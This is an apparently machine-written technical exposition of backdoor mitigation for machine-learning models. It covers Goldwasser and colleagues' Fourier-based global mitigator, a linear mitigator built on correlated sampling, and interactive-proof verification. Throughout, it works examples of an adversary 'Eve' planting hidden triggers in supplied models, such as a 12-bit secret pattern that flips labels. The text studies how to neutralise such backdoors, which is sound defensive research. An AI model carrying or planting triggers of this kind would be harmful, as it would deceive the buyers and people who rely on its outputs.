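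The order of the quantifiers matters in privacy too. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) studies learning algorithms whose output stays close to a reference distribution whatever training sample they receive. If one reference distribution must serve every population, then under several measures of closeness, the function classes these algorithms can learn are exactly those learnable with pure differential privacy, the strict version described above. If the reference distribution may depend on the population, they are those learnable with approximate differential privacy, which relaxes the guarantee slightly. The definition of backdoor removal also lets the reference distribution depend on the population, with suspect models in place of training samples.

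The analogy with differential privacy is weaker when it comes to the baseline. In differential privacy, the baseline is the result without a person's record, which that person has no reason to object to. Here, the buyer of a model has to judge whether the canonical distribution is benign. The theorems don't define this distribution by honest training or a random choice among accurate models, though both would be attractive candidates. For linear labels, the canonical function is a linear function that fits the population. For the Fourier method, the canonical distribution is what the mitigator would output if it queried a clean function close to the ground truth. (This distribution changes with s, which sets the number of clean samples, so strictly the defender has to choose it after s. This is harmless because the defender still chooses before Eve does.) Both depend only on the task, so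 Eve cannot use them to target anyone.

### Canonical labels can be wrong

A benign label can still be wrong. Suppose the tax people owe follows a linear rule for 99.5% of filings and departs from it by thousands of dollars for the rest. The linear mitigator returns a label close to the rule for every filing, so it is wrong on the exceptions. If the supplier was honest and its model had learned the exceptions, mitigation replaces those correct labels with wrong ones, although the damage stays within the promised loss. Eve can also still look for filings that the linear rule misjudges and sell the list, but she can no longer choose which filings those are.

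The problem does not arise when the labels follow the rule everywhere to within the tolerance. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their mitigator for polynomials then returns labels close to the true ones at every input.

A rival definition does require the true answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the attacker changes a function's value at one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which for a yes-or-no function amounts to knowing the correct label there. The defender can inspect the model's code, but the only labels available come from the suspect model, and the attacker also chooses the population distribution and the true function. Defence is possible because the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

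Goldwasser and colleagues take the population as given and let the attacker choose the input, which is nearly the opposite of the game. They also allow noisy labels, whereas the game assumes that some function in a known class labels everything correctly. Their definition fits Eve's list of favoured people better, since she chooses those people herself, but under it the tax office gets only canonical labels.

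### What the buyer can check and what the buyer must assume

The guarantee covers only suspect models with loss at most ε₀. The buyer can check this on clean samples first, so it doesn't have to be assumed. The basic linear mitigator requires a loss of at most 1%, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples to check. Eve must not know the samples in advance, or she could supply a model that is accurate on them and inaccurate elsewhere.

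The other precondition is that the population distribution belongs to a family of "nice" distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues know of no general condition that is both necessary and sufficient, so they prove security for particular families. In these families, the inputs are uniformly distributed over the domain, and the labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function whose Fourier coefficients are all either zero or fairly large.

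Buyers can also sometimes test whether the population is nice. For linear functions, a 2018 method can do this with few samples under certain conditions. For some global mitigators, it might be possible to prove that an accurate output implies a nice population, so the buyer would only have to measure accuracy. In general, though, buyers have to assume niceness, which is the scheme's only security assumption. If the assumption is false, the buyer may not notice, because the output could do well on fresh clean samples and still contain some of Eve's choices.

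The attacker must also be unable to influence the population distribution. The guarantee holds however the backdoor got into the suspect model, even if an honest supplier unknowingly trained on poisoned data. But it offers no protection if someone corrupts the labels the buyer treats as correct. Suppose a bribed auditor clears every filing prepared by a certain accountant. Those filings will then be labeled honest both in the office's samples and in the population distribution that defines the canonical model, so being close to that model does not protect the office. Alam and Saalmann describe a similar limit for cryptographic protocols, which can force a participant to carry out the right computation but cannot stop it from using false data.

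### Cheaper than training from scratch

Throwing Eve's model away and training a new one gives perfect security under this definition, since the distance is zero if the canonical distribution is the output of that same training. Requiring a mitigator to use far fewer resources than retraining is therefore an additional condition. Goldwasser and colleagues require only polynomial running time in their formal definition and discuss the stricter condition separately. Alam and Saalmann include it in their definition.

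Neither specifies how large the saving must be, and the answer depends on which resources are scarce. A clean label for a tax filing requires an audit, while a query takes a moment of computing time, so a tax office might prefer a million queries to a thousand audits. Relearning a linear function of n variables takes on the order of n clean samples. The basic linear mitigator uses no clean samples, and its number of queries doesn't grow with n. Checking the suspect model's accuracy takes some samples, but their number doesn't depend on n either, so the saving appears when n is large.

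Any such saving has to come from the queries. Clean samples come at random inputs, but the buyer can query Eve's model at any input and use earlier answers to choose the next one. This freedom hardly helps when the labels have no structure, because the answer at one input reveals nothing about the label at another. It can help much more with some structured functions. Parity functions, the standard example, are easy to learn from queries, but learning them from noisy random samples is believed to be infeasible.

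## Relearning a clean model from its large Fourier coefficients

Some labellings are sums of a few simple terms. Most of the work of learning such a labelling from random samples is finding which terms it contains, and queries make that much easier. In Goldwasser and colleagues' global mitigator, the buyer therefore queries the suspect model to find the terms, discards everything else about it, and measures the size of each term on clean samples.

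### Functions as sums of products

Write an input as n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each +1 or −1, and let the label be +1 for "not fraud" and −1 for "fraud". For a set S of positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the inputs at those positions. This is the parity function of the earlier self-correctors, written with +1 in place of 0 and −1 in place of 1. Every real-valued function f on these inputs has exactly one expansion of the form

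f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of positions. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f at S. It equals the correlation of f with the product, that is, the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient.

The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

At (+1, +1, −1) this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is the majority value. The coefficient of x₁ is ½ because majority agrees with x₁ on three quarters of all inputs and disagrees on one quarter. If a model takes 100 variables but its output depends on only these three, the formula stays the same and the other coefficients, about 10³⁰ of them, are all zero.

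By Parseval's identity, the average of f(x)² equals the sum of f's squared coefficients. If f takes values ±1, both equal 1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients have absolute value τ or more. The identity also applies to the difference between two functions f and h, so the average of (f(x) − h(x))² equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Two functions that are close on average therefore have nearly the same coefficient at every S.

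A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Majority of three is ½-heavy. A single parity is 1-heavy however many positions it covers, so a heavy function can have a high degree.

### Finding the large coefficients by queries

The buyer can easily estimate one coefficient by querying the model at random inputs, multiplying each answer by χ_S(x) and averaging the results. According to *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. But a model with 100 input variables has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, and the buyer doesn't know which ones to estimate.

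Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a way around this in 1989, for use in cryptography. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later generalised it to all real-valued functions on bit strings, and were the first to explicitly treat functions with several large coefficients. The algorithm is called either Goldreich-Levin or Kushilevitz-Mansour. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes it as a branch-and-bound search, which discards whole groups of candidates at once.

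The search goes through the positions in order. It first splits all sets into those that contain position 1 and those that don't, then splits each group the same way for position 2, and so on. After k steps, a branch consists of all the sets that have the same members, T, among the first k positions. The weight of the branch is the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets.

A branch can contain an astronomical number of sets, but estimating its weight takes only pairs of queries. The buyer draws random values z for the last n − k inputs and two independent random lists, u and v, for the first k. They query the model at (u, z) and (v, z), and compute

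f(u, z) · f(v, z) · χ_T(u) · χ_T(v).

The average of this quantity is the weight of the branch. For a fixed z, averaging f(u, z)χ_T(u) over all u cancels every term from other branches and leaves a function A(z) whose coefficients are those of the branch. Since u and v are independent, the average of the product for this z is A(z)². By Parseval's identity, the average of A(z)² over all z is the sum of the squared coefficients.

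The search discards a branch if its estimated weight is below τ²/2. If the estimates are accurate to within τ²/4, a branch with a coefficient of size τ always survives, because its weight is at least τ². Every surviving branch has a weight of at least τ²/4, and the weights add up to at most 1, so at most 4/τ² branches survive at any level. After n levels, each surviving branch is a single set, and these sets form the list. The search makes at most 8n/τ² estimates in total.

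For the majority function on the first three of 100 inputs, the search makes two estimates at the first level and four at the second. After that it has four live branches, each of weight ¼. At every later level, each live branch splits into one branch that keeps all its weight and one that has none, so each of the remaining 98 levels takes eight estimates, for a total of 790.

*Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives the number of queries as n log(n/δ) times a power of 1/τ, where δ is the failure probability. The number therefore grows mildly with n and is large mainly when τ is small. The buyer also has to choose τ in advance. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) ran the search on a neural network that encodes 100-bit messages and found that the threshold and the number of queries had to be chosen together. The researchers settled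 on 800 queries and a first threshold of 0.5. The estimates converged quickly for a part of the encoder that was probably a single parity.

### Keeping the list and discarding the values

*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the usual way to learn with this search, in which the learner lists the large coefficients and then estimates each one with further queries to the same function. A buyer who did this with a suspect model would copy some of its corruption. Each coefficient might be only slightly off, but Eve could arrange the errors so that they add up at one chosen input.

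The mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues changes the second step:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin search on the suspect model to get a list of sets.
2. Draw m clean samples (xᵢ, yᵢ). For each set S on the list, compute ḡ(S), the average of χ_S(xᵢ)yᵢ over the samples.
3. Output the function g(x) = Σ ḡ(S)χ_S(x), where the sum runs over the list. For yes-or-no labels, output its sign.

The suspect model contributes only the list. Its answers affect nothing after the first step.

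Suppose each input has 100 bits and the correct label is the majority of the first three. Eve's model gives the correct label except when 12 of the other bits match a secret pattern, in which case it gives the opposite label. A random input matches the pattern with probability 1/4,096. Each reversed answer changes f(x) by 2, so no Fourier coefficient can change by more than 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

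In this case, the backdoor shrinks the four large coefficients from 0.5 to about 0.49976 and adds 16,380 new ones, each of size 1/4,096. These small terms nearly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but on an input with the secret pattern they add up and reverse the answer. Almost all of the backdoor is therefore in coefficients about 2,000 times smaller than the four large ones, and the search discards them.

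With 5,000 pairs of queries per level, shared among all the branches at that level, the search takes a million queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it fails to return the right four sets is below one in a million. About 510 clean samples are enough to estimate all four coefficients to within ¼, with the same bound on failure. The four errors then add up to less than 1, so the sign of g equals the majority on every input, including those with Eve's pattern.

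A real exception to the majority rule, correctly learned by an honest supplier, would disappear in the same way.

This task doesn't require Eve's model. Only 166,751 sets have three positions or fewer, and about 850 clean samples are enough to estimate all their coefficients at once to the same accuracy. A laptop can do that in seconds. The method becomes useful when there are too many candidate sets to try.

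### Why every accurate model gives the same list

The security proof compares the suspect model f with a τ-heavy function h that best fits the correct labels. The function h depends only on the population distribution, and the buyer never needs to know h.

Assume that f and h both have a squared loss (the average squared difference from the correct label) of at most ε₀. The square root of an average squared difference behaves like a distance, so f and h are each within √ε₀ of the labels and within 2√ε₀ of each other. If ε₀ is at most (τ/6)², this distance is at most τ/3, and by Parseval's identity each coefficient of f is within τ/3 of the same coefficient of h.

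Each non-zero coefficient of h has magnitude at least τ, so the corresponding coefficient of f has magnitude at least 2τ/3. Where h's coefficient is zero, f's has magnitude at most τ/3. The buyer sets the search to return every set whose coefficient in f has magnitude at least 2τ/3 and none whose coefficient has magnitude below τ/2, so the search returns exactly the sets where h's coefficient is non-zero.

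Eve can choose any f within the accuracy limit, but she can't change this list. The remaining steps use only the list and the clean samples, which are independent of f. So the output has the same distribution for every accurate suspect model, unless the search fails because of its random queries. This happens with probability negligible in the security parameter s, so the method achieves total variation security, the strictest kind defined earlier. Here, h is the clean function that defines the canonical distribution.

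A similar calculation shows that the output g is accurate. Sets missing from the list add no more to the squared loss of g than to that of h. For the sets on the list, we can estimate each coefficient from the samples to within a small error, and by Parseval's identity these errors contribute the sum of their squares to the loss. The list has at most 4/τ² sets, so if each squared error is at most τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)/4, the sum is at most ε₁ − ε₀, and the squared loss of g is at most ε₁.

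### How accurate the suspect model has to be

The resulting theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers labels between −1 and 1 and inputs that are uniformly distributed over all strings of n signs. If some τ-heavy function has a squared loss of at most ε₀, and ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)², the algorithm is a total variation secure global mitigator that takes loss ε₀ to any chosen loss ε₁ > ε₀. It uses a number of queries polynomial in n, 1/τ and s, and on the order of

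(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀))

clean samples.

For yes-or-no labels, loss is the probability of a wrong answer. A wrong answer has a squared error of 4, since +1 and −1 differ by 2, and this factor of 4 tightens the condition to ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)² and ε₁ > 4ε₀. For majority of three, the limit on ε₀ is 1/576, or about 0.17%. Eve's 12-bit backdoor has an error of 1/4,096, well below that.

The fraud screener from the start does not qualify. No coefficient of a yes-or-no function can exceed 1, so the error limit is at most 1/144, or about 0.7%, and a model that is wrong on 10% of filings never meets it. The heavy function h must also stay within this limit, and noise in the labels counts toward its error because h can't predict it.

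Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their technique can't tolerate a squared loss of τ². Suppose the true labelling has coefficients of exactly τ at two sets, S₁ and S₂. Eve could supply the true function with either the S₁ or the S₂ term deleted, and the squared loss would be τ² in both cases. The search can't find the deleted term, so the list would depend on which term she deleted. They conclude that a higher limit, if possible, would require new ideas.

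This example uses functions with arbitrary real values, but for yes-or-no labels a more direct argument gives a much higher limit. Two yes-or-no functions that disagree on a fraction p of inputs have coefficients that differ by at most 2p, as in the backdoor example. If f and h are each wrong with probability at most ε₀, they disagree on at most 2ε₀ of inputs, so their coefficients differ by at most 4ε₀. This is at most τ/3 when ε₀ ≤ τ/12, and the rest of the proof still holds. For majority of three, the limit rises from 0.17% to about 4%. The new limit still excludes the fraud screener, because τ/12 can't exceed 8.3%.

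The requirement of uniform inputs is harder to relax. The coefficients are averages that weight all inputs equally, while the loss weights inputs by how often they occur in practice, and the proof requires the two weightings to be the same. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) describes extensions of Fourier methods in ordinary learning theory to inputs that are independent but not evenly balanced, but the mitigation theorem doesn't cover this case.

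### Ten questions out of a thousand

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input variables. A decision tree of depth k applies at most k yes-or-no tests to an input, where each test may depend on the earlier results, and then gives a label. Both have degree at most k. A tree can be much more complicated than a junta because different inputs can lead to different tests.

Goldwasser and colleagues use functions of degree log₂ n as their main example of a task where mitigation beats learning from scratch. With n = 1,024 yes-or-no facts about each filing, log₂ n is 10, so this class includes every decision tree that reaches an answer after at most ten questions.

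Every Boolean function of degree d is τ-heavy for τ = 2^(1−d), because its Fourier coefficients are integer multiples of that number. When d = log n, τ is 2/n. The number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/τ, so in this case it is polynomial in n.

The standard way to learn such a function from random samples is the low-degree algorithm, which Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan published in 1993. It uses clean samples to estimate the coefficient of every set of at most d positions. When d = log n, its running time is on the order of n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial. For n = 1,024, this expression equals 2¹⁰⁰, and the algorithm has to estimate about 3.4 × 10²³ coefficients, one for each set of at most ten positions.

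The price of a higher degree is a stricter accuracy requirement. For n = 1,024:

| Degree | τ | Allowed error, (τ/12)² | Allowed error, τ/12 | Coefficients for the low-degree algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 in 2,304 | 1 in 48 | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 in 36,864 | 1 in 192 | 9.3 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1 in 38 million | 1 in 6,144 | 3.4 × 10²³ |

At degree 3, the buyer can learn the function without any help. At degree 10 this is infeasible, but the published theorem requires a suspect model that errs on at most 1/(36n²) of inputs, or one in 38 million. To confirm that error rate with 95% confidence, the buyer would need to test the model on about 113 million labelled inputs and find no mistakes. The direct argument for yes-or-no labels reduces the number of inputs needed to about 18,000, which is demanding but possible.

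The mitigator also needs many clean samples to re-estimate the coefficients. To keep the output's loss within a constant factor of ε₀ = 1/(36n²), the formula requires on the order of s·n⁴ samples, which is about a trillion times s for n = 1,024. This upper bound may be loose. Far fewer samples contain enough information to identify a junta. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of quantum and classical learning, gives about 2ᵏ log n samples for a k-junta, or roughly 10,000 here, if the learner has time to try all sets of k inputs.

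So the method reduces computing time but not the number of clean labels needed. That makes it a poor fit for a tax office, where each label requires an audit. It would suit a buyer who has plenty of labelled data but can't search through all the combinations of features.

Even the saving in time holds only for large enough n. At n = 1,024, the branch-by-branch search described above would make more than 10¹⁷ queries, because it has to estimate weights of about one part in a million at each of 1,024 levels. More efficient versions may need fewer queries, but a polynomial running time does not guarantee that a method is practical at this size.

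### Is learning juntas still believed to be hard?

Mitigation would have no advantage at degree log n if somebody found a fast way to learn these functions from random samples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a conjecture from the early 1990s that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even (log n)-juntas this way. Decision trees can compute these juntas, so a fast algorithm for learning trees would also learn juntas, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). According to the same survey, learning a k-junta with queries takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, which is polynomial in n when k = log n.

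A learner without queries can try all sets of k inputs, which takes time on the order of nᵏ. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) reports that the best algorithms for uniform inputs take time of about n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k), the second dating from 2012, and calls further progress on the exponent a major open problem. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, n^(0.6k) is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. This is not obviously worse than the 10¹⁷ queries above, so a buyer whose ground truth is a junta of this size might do as well without Eve's model. The faster junta algorithms don't apply to general decision trees.

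The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 settled many old questions in this field, but apparently not how fast juntas can be learned. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the theoretical results that OpenAI released in October, contains no title on learning juntas. However, one piece of evidence that the problem is hard no longer holds. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) cites a proof that learning k-juntas takes time n^Ω(k), where the exponent is at least proportional to k, when the inputs can have any distribution. That proof assumes a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* declared false later in October 2026.

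The lost proof never covered uniform inputs, the case that matters here, and the refutation doesn't provide a fast algorithm for learning juntas. The hardness of learning (log n)-juntas from uniform samples therefore still seems to be a conjecture in late 2026. An unconditional proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a small junta that fits the samples.

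For heavy functions of high degree, the advantage over training from scratch depends on a different assumption, that learning parity with noise is hard. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists this question as open in September 2026. A parity of 500 out of 1,024 inputs, for example, has only one nonzero coefficient, of size 1, so the search finds it quickly, while the low-degree algorithm is no use.

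### Getting the list from an untrusted prover

The idea of taking a list of coefficients from an untrusted party and measuring their values oneself is older than its use against backdoors. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) used it for a buyer who hires a company to do the learning. The company (the prover) can query the true function, for example by running experiments of its choice, while the buyer (the verifier) has only random clean samples. The verifier wants a model nearly as good as the best function with at most t non-zero Fourier coefficients, and must not accept a bad one, however much computing power a dishonest prover has.

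If the prover just sent a list of large coefficients, false entries would do little harm, because the verifier would estimate their values from clean samples and find them close to zero. The danger is that the prover could leave out a large coefficient, which the verifier couldn't detect from random samples alone because there are too many sets to check.

The protocol therefore has the verifier run a version of the Goldreich–Levin search and ask the prover only for the answers to its queries. The search relies on the fact that flipping input i changes χ_S(x) exactly when i belongs to S. In each round, the verifier takes a few clean samples whose labels it keeps secret, about 16 for n = 100 and τ = ½. It flips one randomly chosen input, i*, in all of them and sends the prover a scrambled description of all the points that can be formed by combining the results. The prover must return the function's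 value at each of these points with each of the n inputs flipped, one at a time. Flipping i* a second time restores the original samples, so the answers include points where the verifier already knows the correct value.

If any of those answers is wrong, the verifier rejects. Otherwise it tries every combination of values that χ_S could take at the few points that generate all the others. One combination must be correct, and for that one, a majority vote over the answers shows whether each i belongs to S.

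To spoil the vote for some input i, the prover must lie about more than a fraction τ/4 of the points with that input flipped. It doesn't know which input is i* or where the known samples are. The verifier picks i* = i with probability 1/n, and a known sample then exposes a lie with probability at least τ/4. A round of effective cheating therefore leads to rejection with probability at least τ/(4n), or 1 in 800 for n = 100 and τ = ½. The verifier repeats the round about (4n/τ) log(1/δ) times and combines all the lists. To hide a coefficient, the prover must cheat in almost every round, and it avoids rejection with probability at most δ.

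This requires the verifier to use on the order of (n/τ) log(n/τ) log(1/δ) clean samples. For majority of three among 100 inputs and δ = 1/1,000, obtaining the list takes roughly 100,000 samples. Querying an accurate suspect model gives the same list and requires clean samples only to check the model's accuracy. The protocol, however, doesn't require anything the prover supplies to be accurate, and the true function doesn't have to be close to one with few coefficients.

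The protocol guarantees only that the final model is accurate on average, so the model can still contain a backdoor. If the true function has many small coefficients, a prover may be able to influence which of them are on the list, and so which inputs the final model gets wrong. The backdoor mitigator prevents this by requiring a gap between large coefficients and zero, which completely determines the list. The protocol also assumes noiseless labels, whereas the mitigator allows a little noise.

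Later work has made the interactive approach more efficient. Shafer's lecture slides, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026), list a 2024 paper by Tom Gur and colleagues with an improved interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, along with protocols for juntas and shallow circuits.

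## Correcting a nearly linear model at one chosen input

The Fourier method replaces a whole model and works on inputs made of plus and minus ones. Many models instead take real numbers and return a number, like the model from Eve's company that estimates the tax a person owes. For such models, Goldwasser and colleagues designed the basic linear mitigator. It labels one chosen input using only queries to the model, if the correct labels nearly follow a linear rule.

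An input x is now a list of n real numbers. All inputs lie in a convex domain X (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) inside the ball of radius 1, and the population distribution is uniform over X. The suspect model f and some affine function h (a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant) must each come within a small tolerance δ₀ of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs. On the remaining inputs, f may return anything. The buyer wants to know h(x*) to within a larger tolerance δ, for an input x* that Eve may have chosen.

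This condition, a bound on the cutoff loss, limits how often the model is far off, but not how far off it is. The buyer could not reliably check an average error. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a function altered only in a tiny region, where it takes enormous positive and negative values. Its average error can be arbitrarily large, yet a limited number of queries will almost never hit that region.

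### Why the trick for bits fails

For a parity function over bits, the corrector adds the program's outputs at x* + r and at r. The natural counterpart for a linear function of real numbers is to draw u uniformly from X and compute f(u) + f(x* − u). The value f(u) is probably good because u is uniform, but f(x* − u) may not be, because subtracting every point of X from x* gives a different set, which may lie mostly outside X. This problem doesn't arise with bits, since adding a fixed string to all bit strings only reorders them.

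Suppose X is the unit ball in 100 dimensions and x* lies 0.6 from the centre. Then x* − u is uniform over a ball of radius 1 centred at x*, and the two balls share only about 0.2% of their volume. The second query therefore lands in the domain about once in 500 draws, and the accuracy condition does not constrain the model's answers outside the domain. Eve can also corrupt every query that lands inside, because these all fall in the shared 0.2% and she may corrupt 1% of the domain. Most points of the ball lie about 0.99 from the centre, and for an x* at that distance the overlap is only about one ten-millionth of each ball's volume.

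Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024) write in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* that proofs of self-correction depend crucially on every query having the right marginal distribution, a condition they call "tricky" over the reals.

### Two uniform points on one ray

The solution is to query two points that lie on a straight line with x* and are each uniformly distributed over X. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain them with what they call a correlated sampling lemma:

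1. Draw x uniformly from X.
2. Follow the ray from x* through x until it reaches the boundary of X, and let t be its length up to there.
3. Draw a new distance r′ between 0 and t with density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ, and let x′ be the point on the ray at distance r′ from x*.

In step 3, the probability that r′ is at most ρ is (ρ/t)ⁿ, so the buyer can sample r′ by drawing a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting r′ = t·V^(1/n).

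To see why x′ is uniform, we can describe each point of X by its direction and distance r from x*. In a narrow cone with its tip at x*, a thin slice at distance r has volume proportional to r^(n−1), because each of its n − 1 dimensions besides thickness grows in proportion to r. Under a uniform distribution, probability is proportional to volume, so once the direction is fixed, the distance has density proportional to r^(n−1). Because X is convex, the ray stays inside it until the boundary, so this density covers the whole interval from 0 to t. The integral of r^(n−1) over that interval is tⁿ/n, and dividing by it gives the formula in step 3.

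Drawing x uniformly is therefore the same as drawing a direction and then a distance from this density. Step 3 keeps the direction and draws a new, independent distance from the same density. The direction and new distance have the same joint distribution as the direction and old distance, so x′ is also uniform over X. Alam and Saalmann state the lemma for any number of points on the line, and polynomials of higher degree require this more general version.

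Drawing x′ uniformly along the ray, instead of with the correct density, could let Eve control far more of the second queries. Let X be the unit ball in 100 dimensions and x* its centre. A uniform draw along the ray puts x′ within distance 1/2 of the centre half the time, although that inner ball contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. The ball of radius 0.955 around the centre contains 1% of the volume, so Eve could corrupt all of it and still meet the accuracy condition. She would then control 95.5% of the second queries, compared with 1% under the correct density.

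Goldwasser and colleagues trace this mistake to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which concerns conditioning on an event of probability zero. A uniform random point has zero probability of lying exactly on a given ray, so its distribution conditional on lying there is undefined until one specifies which regions shrink to the ray. Tubes with the same width along their whole length give a uniform distribution along the ray, while cones with their tip at x* give a density proportional to r^(n−1). Cones are the right choice here because the procedure selects a ray by its direction from x*.

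### Extrapolating back to the input

Along the ray, h depends only on the distance r from x*. It has the form αr + β, and β is the value at x* that the buyer wants. Two values determine a straight line, so if r and r′ are the distances of x and x′, the buyer can extrapolate back to distance zero:

g = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′).

If f equals h at both points, the terms in α cancel and g = β.

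The full algorithm has a security parameter s, which the buyer raises to make failure less likely:

1. Draw 320s pairs (x, x′) with the sampling procedure, and compute λ for each.
2. Drop every pair for which |λ| exceeds 4n.
3. Query f at both points of each remaining pair, and compute g.
4. Output the median of these values.

The second step is necessary because λ becomes huge when the two points are close together, so even a tiny error in f can cause a large error in g. The decision to drop a pair depends only on where its points lie, so Eve's answers can't influence it. The final step uses a median because corrupted answers can be arbitrarily large, and a single one could ruin an average. The majority vote used for bits would not work here, since even accurate real-valued answers rarely match exactly.

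### An example with 100 variables

Suppose the tax estimator takes 100 numbers from each filing, X is the unit ball, and x* is at its centre. The distance of a random point from the centre is below 0.986 a quarter of the time and above 0.997 another quarter of the time. If x lies at the first of these distances and x′ at the second, the extrapolation formula becomes

g = 91.5·f(x) − 90.5·f(x′).

The points are nearly the same distance from x*, and the algorithm has to extrapolate over a distance about ninety times the short gap between them. This magnifies small errors in the model about a hundredfold.

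The theorem sets δ₀ at δ/(20n). If the tax office wants estimates within $100 of the linear rule, both the model and the rule must therefore be within 5 cents of the correct label on 99% of filings. When both are that close on a filing, the model is within 10 cents of the rule. An answer that is 10 cents too high at x makes g $9.15 too high. If the answer at x′ is also 10 cents too low, g is $18.20 too high. If both answers are 10 cents too high, the errors nearly cancel and g is 10 cents too high. To do damage, Eve therefore needs errors that change with the distance from x*, which let her steer the label within the tolerance.

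With only 100 variables, the office could instead fit the rule by ordinary regression on a few hundred clean samples. The method saves more labels as the number of variables grows, but it also requires a more accurate model. With 100,000 variables, the same $100 tolerance would require the model to be accurate to within 0.005 cents on 99% of filings.

Rounding alone can break the condition. A model that rounds to whole dollars can be off by 50 cents, ten times the limit in the example. Arora and colleagues (2026) allow every answer to be off by up to some amount η when they test whether a function is linear in at most k of its n variables. There too, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, but more variables require more precise answers, because η must be smaller than roughly the smallest non-zero coefficient divided by (nk)².

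### Where the factor 20n comes from

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the guarantee by bounding how often a pair gives the algorithm misleading values and how far off the other pairs can be. A pair is bad if f or h misses the correct label by more than δ₀ at x or at x′. Each of these four possible failures has a probability of at most 1%, because both points are uniform, so a pair is bad with probability at most 4%. In a good pair, f and h are both within δ₀ of the correct label at each point, so f is within 2δ₀ of h at both points.

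Dropping pairs could increase the share of bad ones, since the good ones might be the ones that the algorithm drops. To limit this effect, the proof shows that at least one pair in eight survives. With probability 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 1/8, one of the two distances falls in the shortest quarter of their distribution and the other in the longest quarter. Then |λ| is at most

4^(1/n) / (3^(1/n) − 1),

which is below 4n for every n and about 92 for n = 100. So even if every bad pair survives, a surviving pair is bad with probability at most 4% × 8 = 32%.

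For a good pair that survives, the error in g is at most (|1 − λ| + |λ|) × 2δ₀. Since |λ| is at most 4n, the sum in parentheses is at most 8n + 1 ≤ 9n, so the error is at most 18n·δ₀. With δ₀ = δ/(20n), this bound equals 0.9δ.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that fewer than 20s of the 320s pairs survive is at most 2e^(−s). If at least 20s survive, the probability that good pairs do not form a majority of them is also at most 2e^(−s). When most of the values lie within 0.9δ of h(x*), so does their median. So for every x*, the output is within 0.9δ of h(x*) with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−s). The function h is the canonical function.

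The remaining 0.1δ allows for the difference between h and the correct label. The correct label is within δ₀ of h on at least 99% of inputs, and δ₀ is less than 0.1δ. So on a random input, the output misses the correct label by δ or more with probability at most 1% + 4e^(−s).

The algorithm queries the model at both points of a pair, but the published proof replaces the value at x with a correct label from the population, which would require a clean sample. The theorem still holds for the algorithm as written, with no clean samples, because an earlier step of the proof bounds the model's error by 2δ₀ at both points.

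### What one prediction costs

With s = 10, the algorithm draws 3,200 pairs and makes at most 6,400 queries to label one input. It fails with probability at most 4e^(−10), or about 1 in 5,500. The running time is proportional to s·n, which is the best possible for this many queries because each query is a list of n numbers.

Learning a linear function from random samples alone requires a number of samples that grows with the input dimension n. Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, proved that even testing whether a function is linear takes on the order of n random samples. With fewer than n samples, some linear function will generally fit the data, whatever the labels are. A tester that can choose its queries needs a number of them that doesn't depend on n.

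The constants in the theorem make the proof simple but are far from the best possible. For large n, |λ| is approximately n divided by a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. A pair therefore survives with probability about e^(−1/4), or 78%, instead of the 1/8 in the proof, so a surviving pair is bad with probability at most about 5%. The buyer can draw pairs until nine survive and then make only 18 queries. The median fails only if at least five of the nine pairs are bad, which happens with probability below 1 in 20,000.

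A stricter cutoff would also improve accuracy. A cutoff of n instead of 4n keeps about 37% of pairs and reduces the largest possible error to about a quarter. The dropped pairs take a little computation but no queries.

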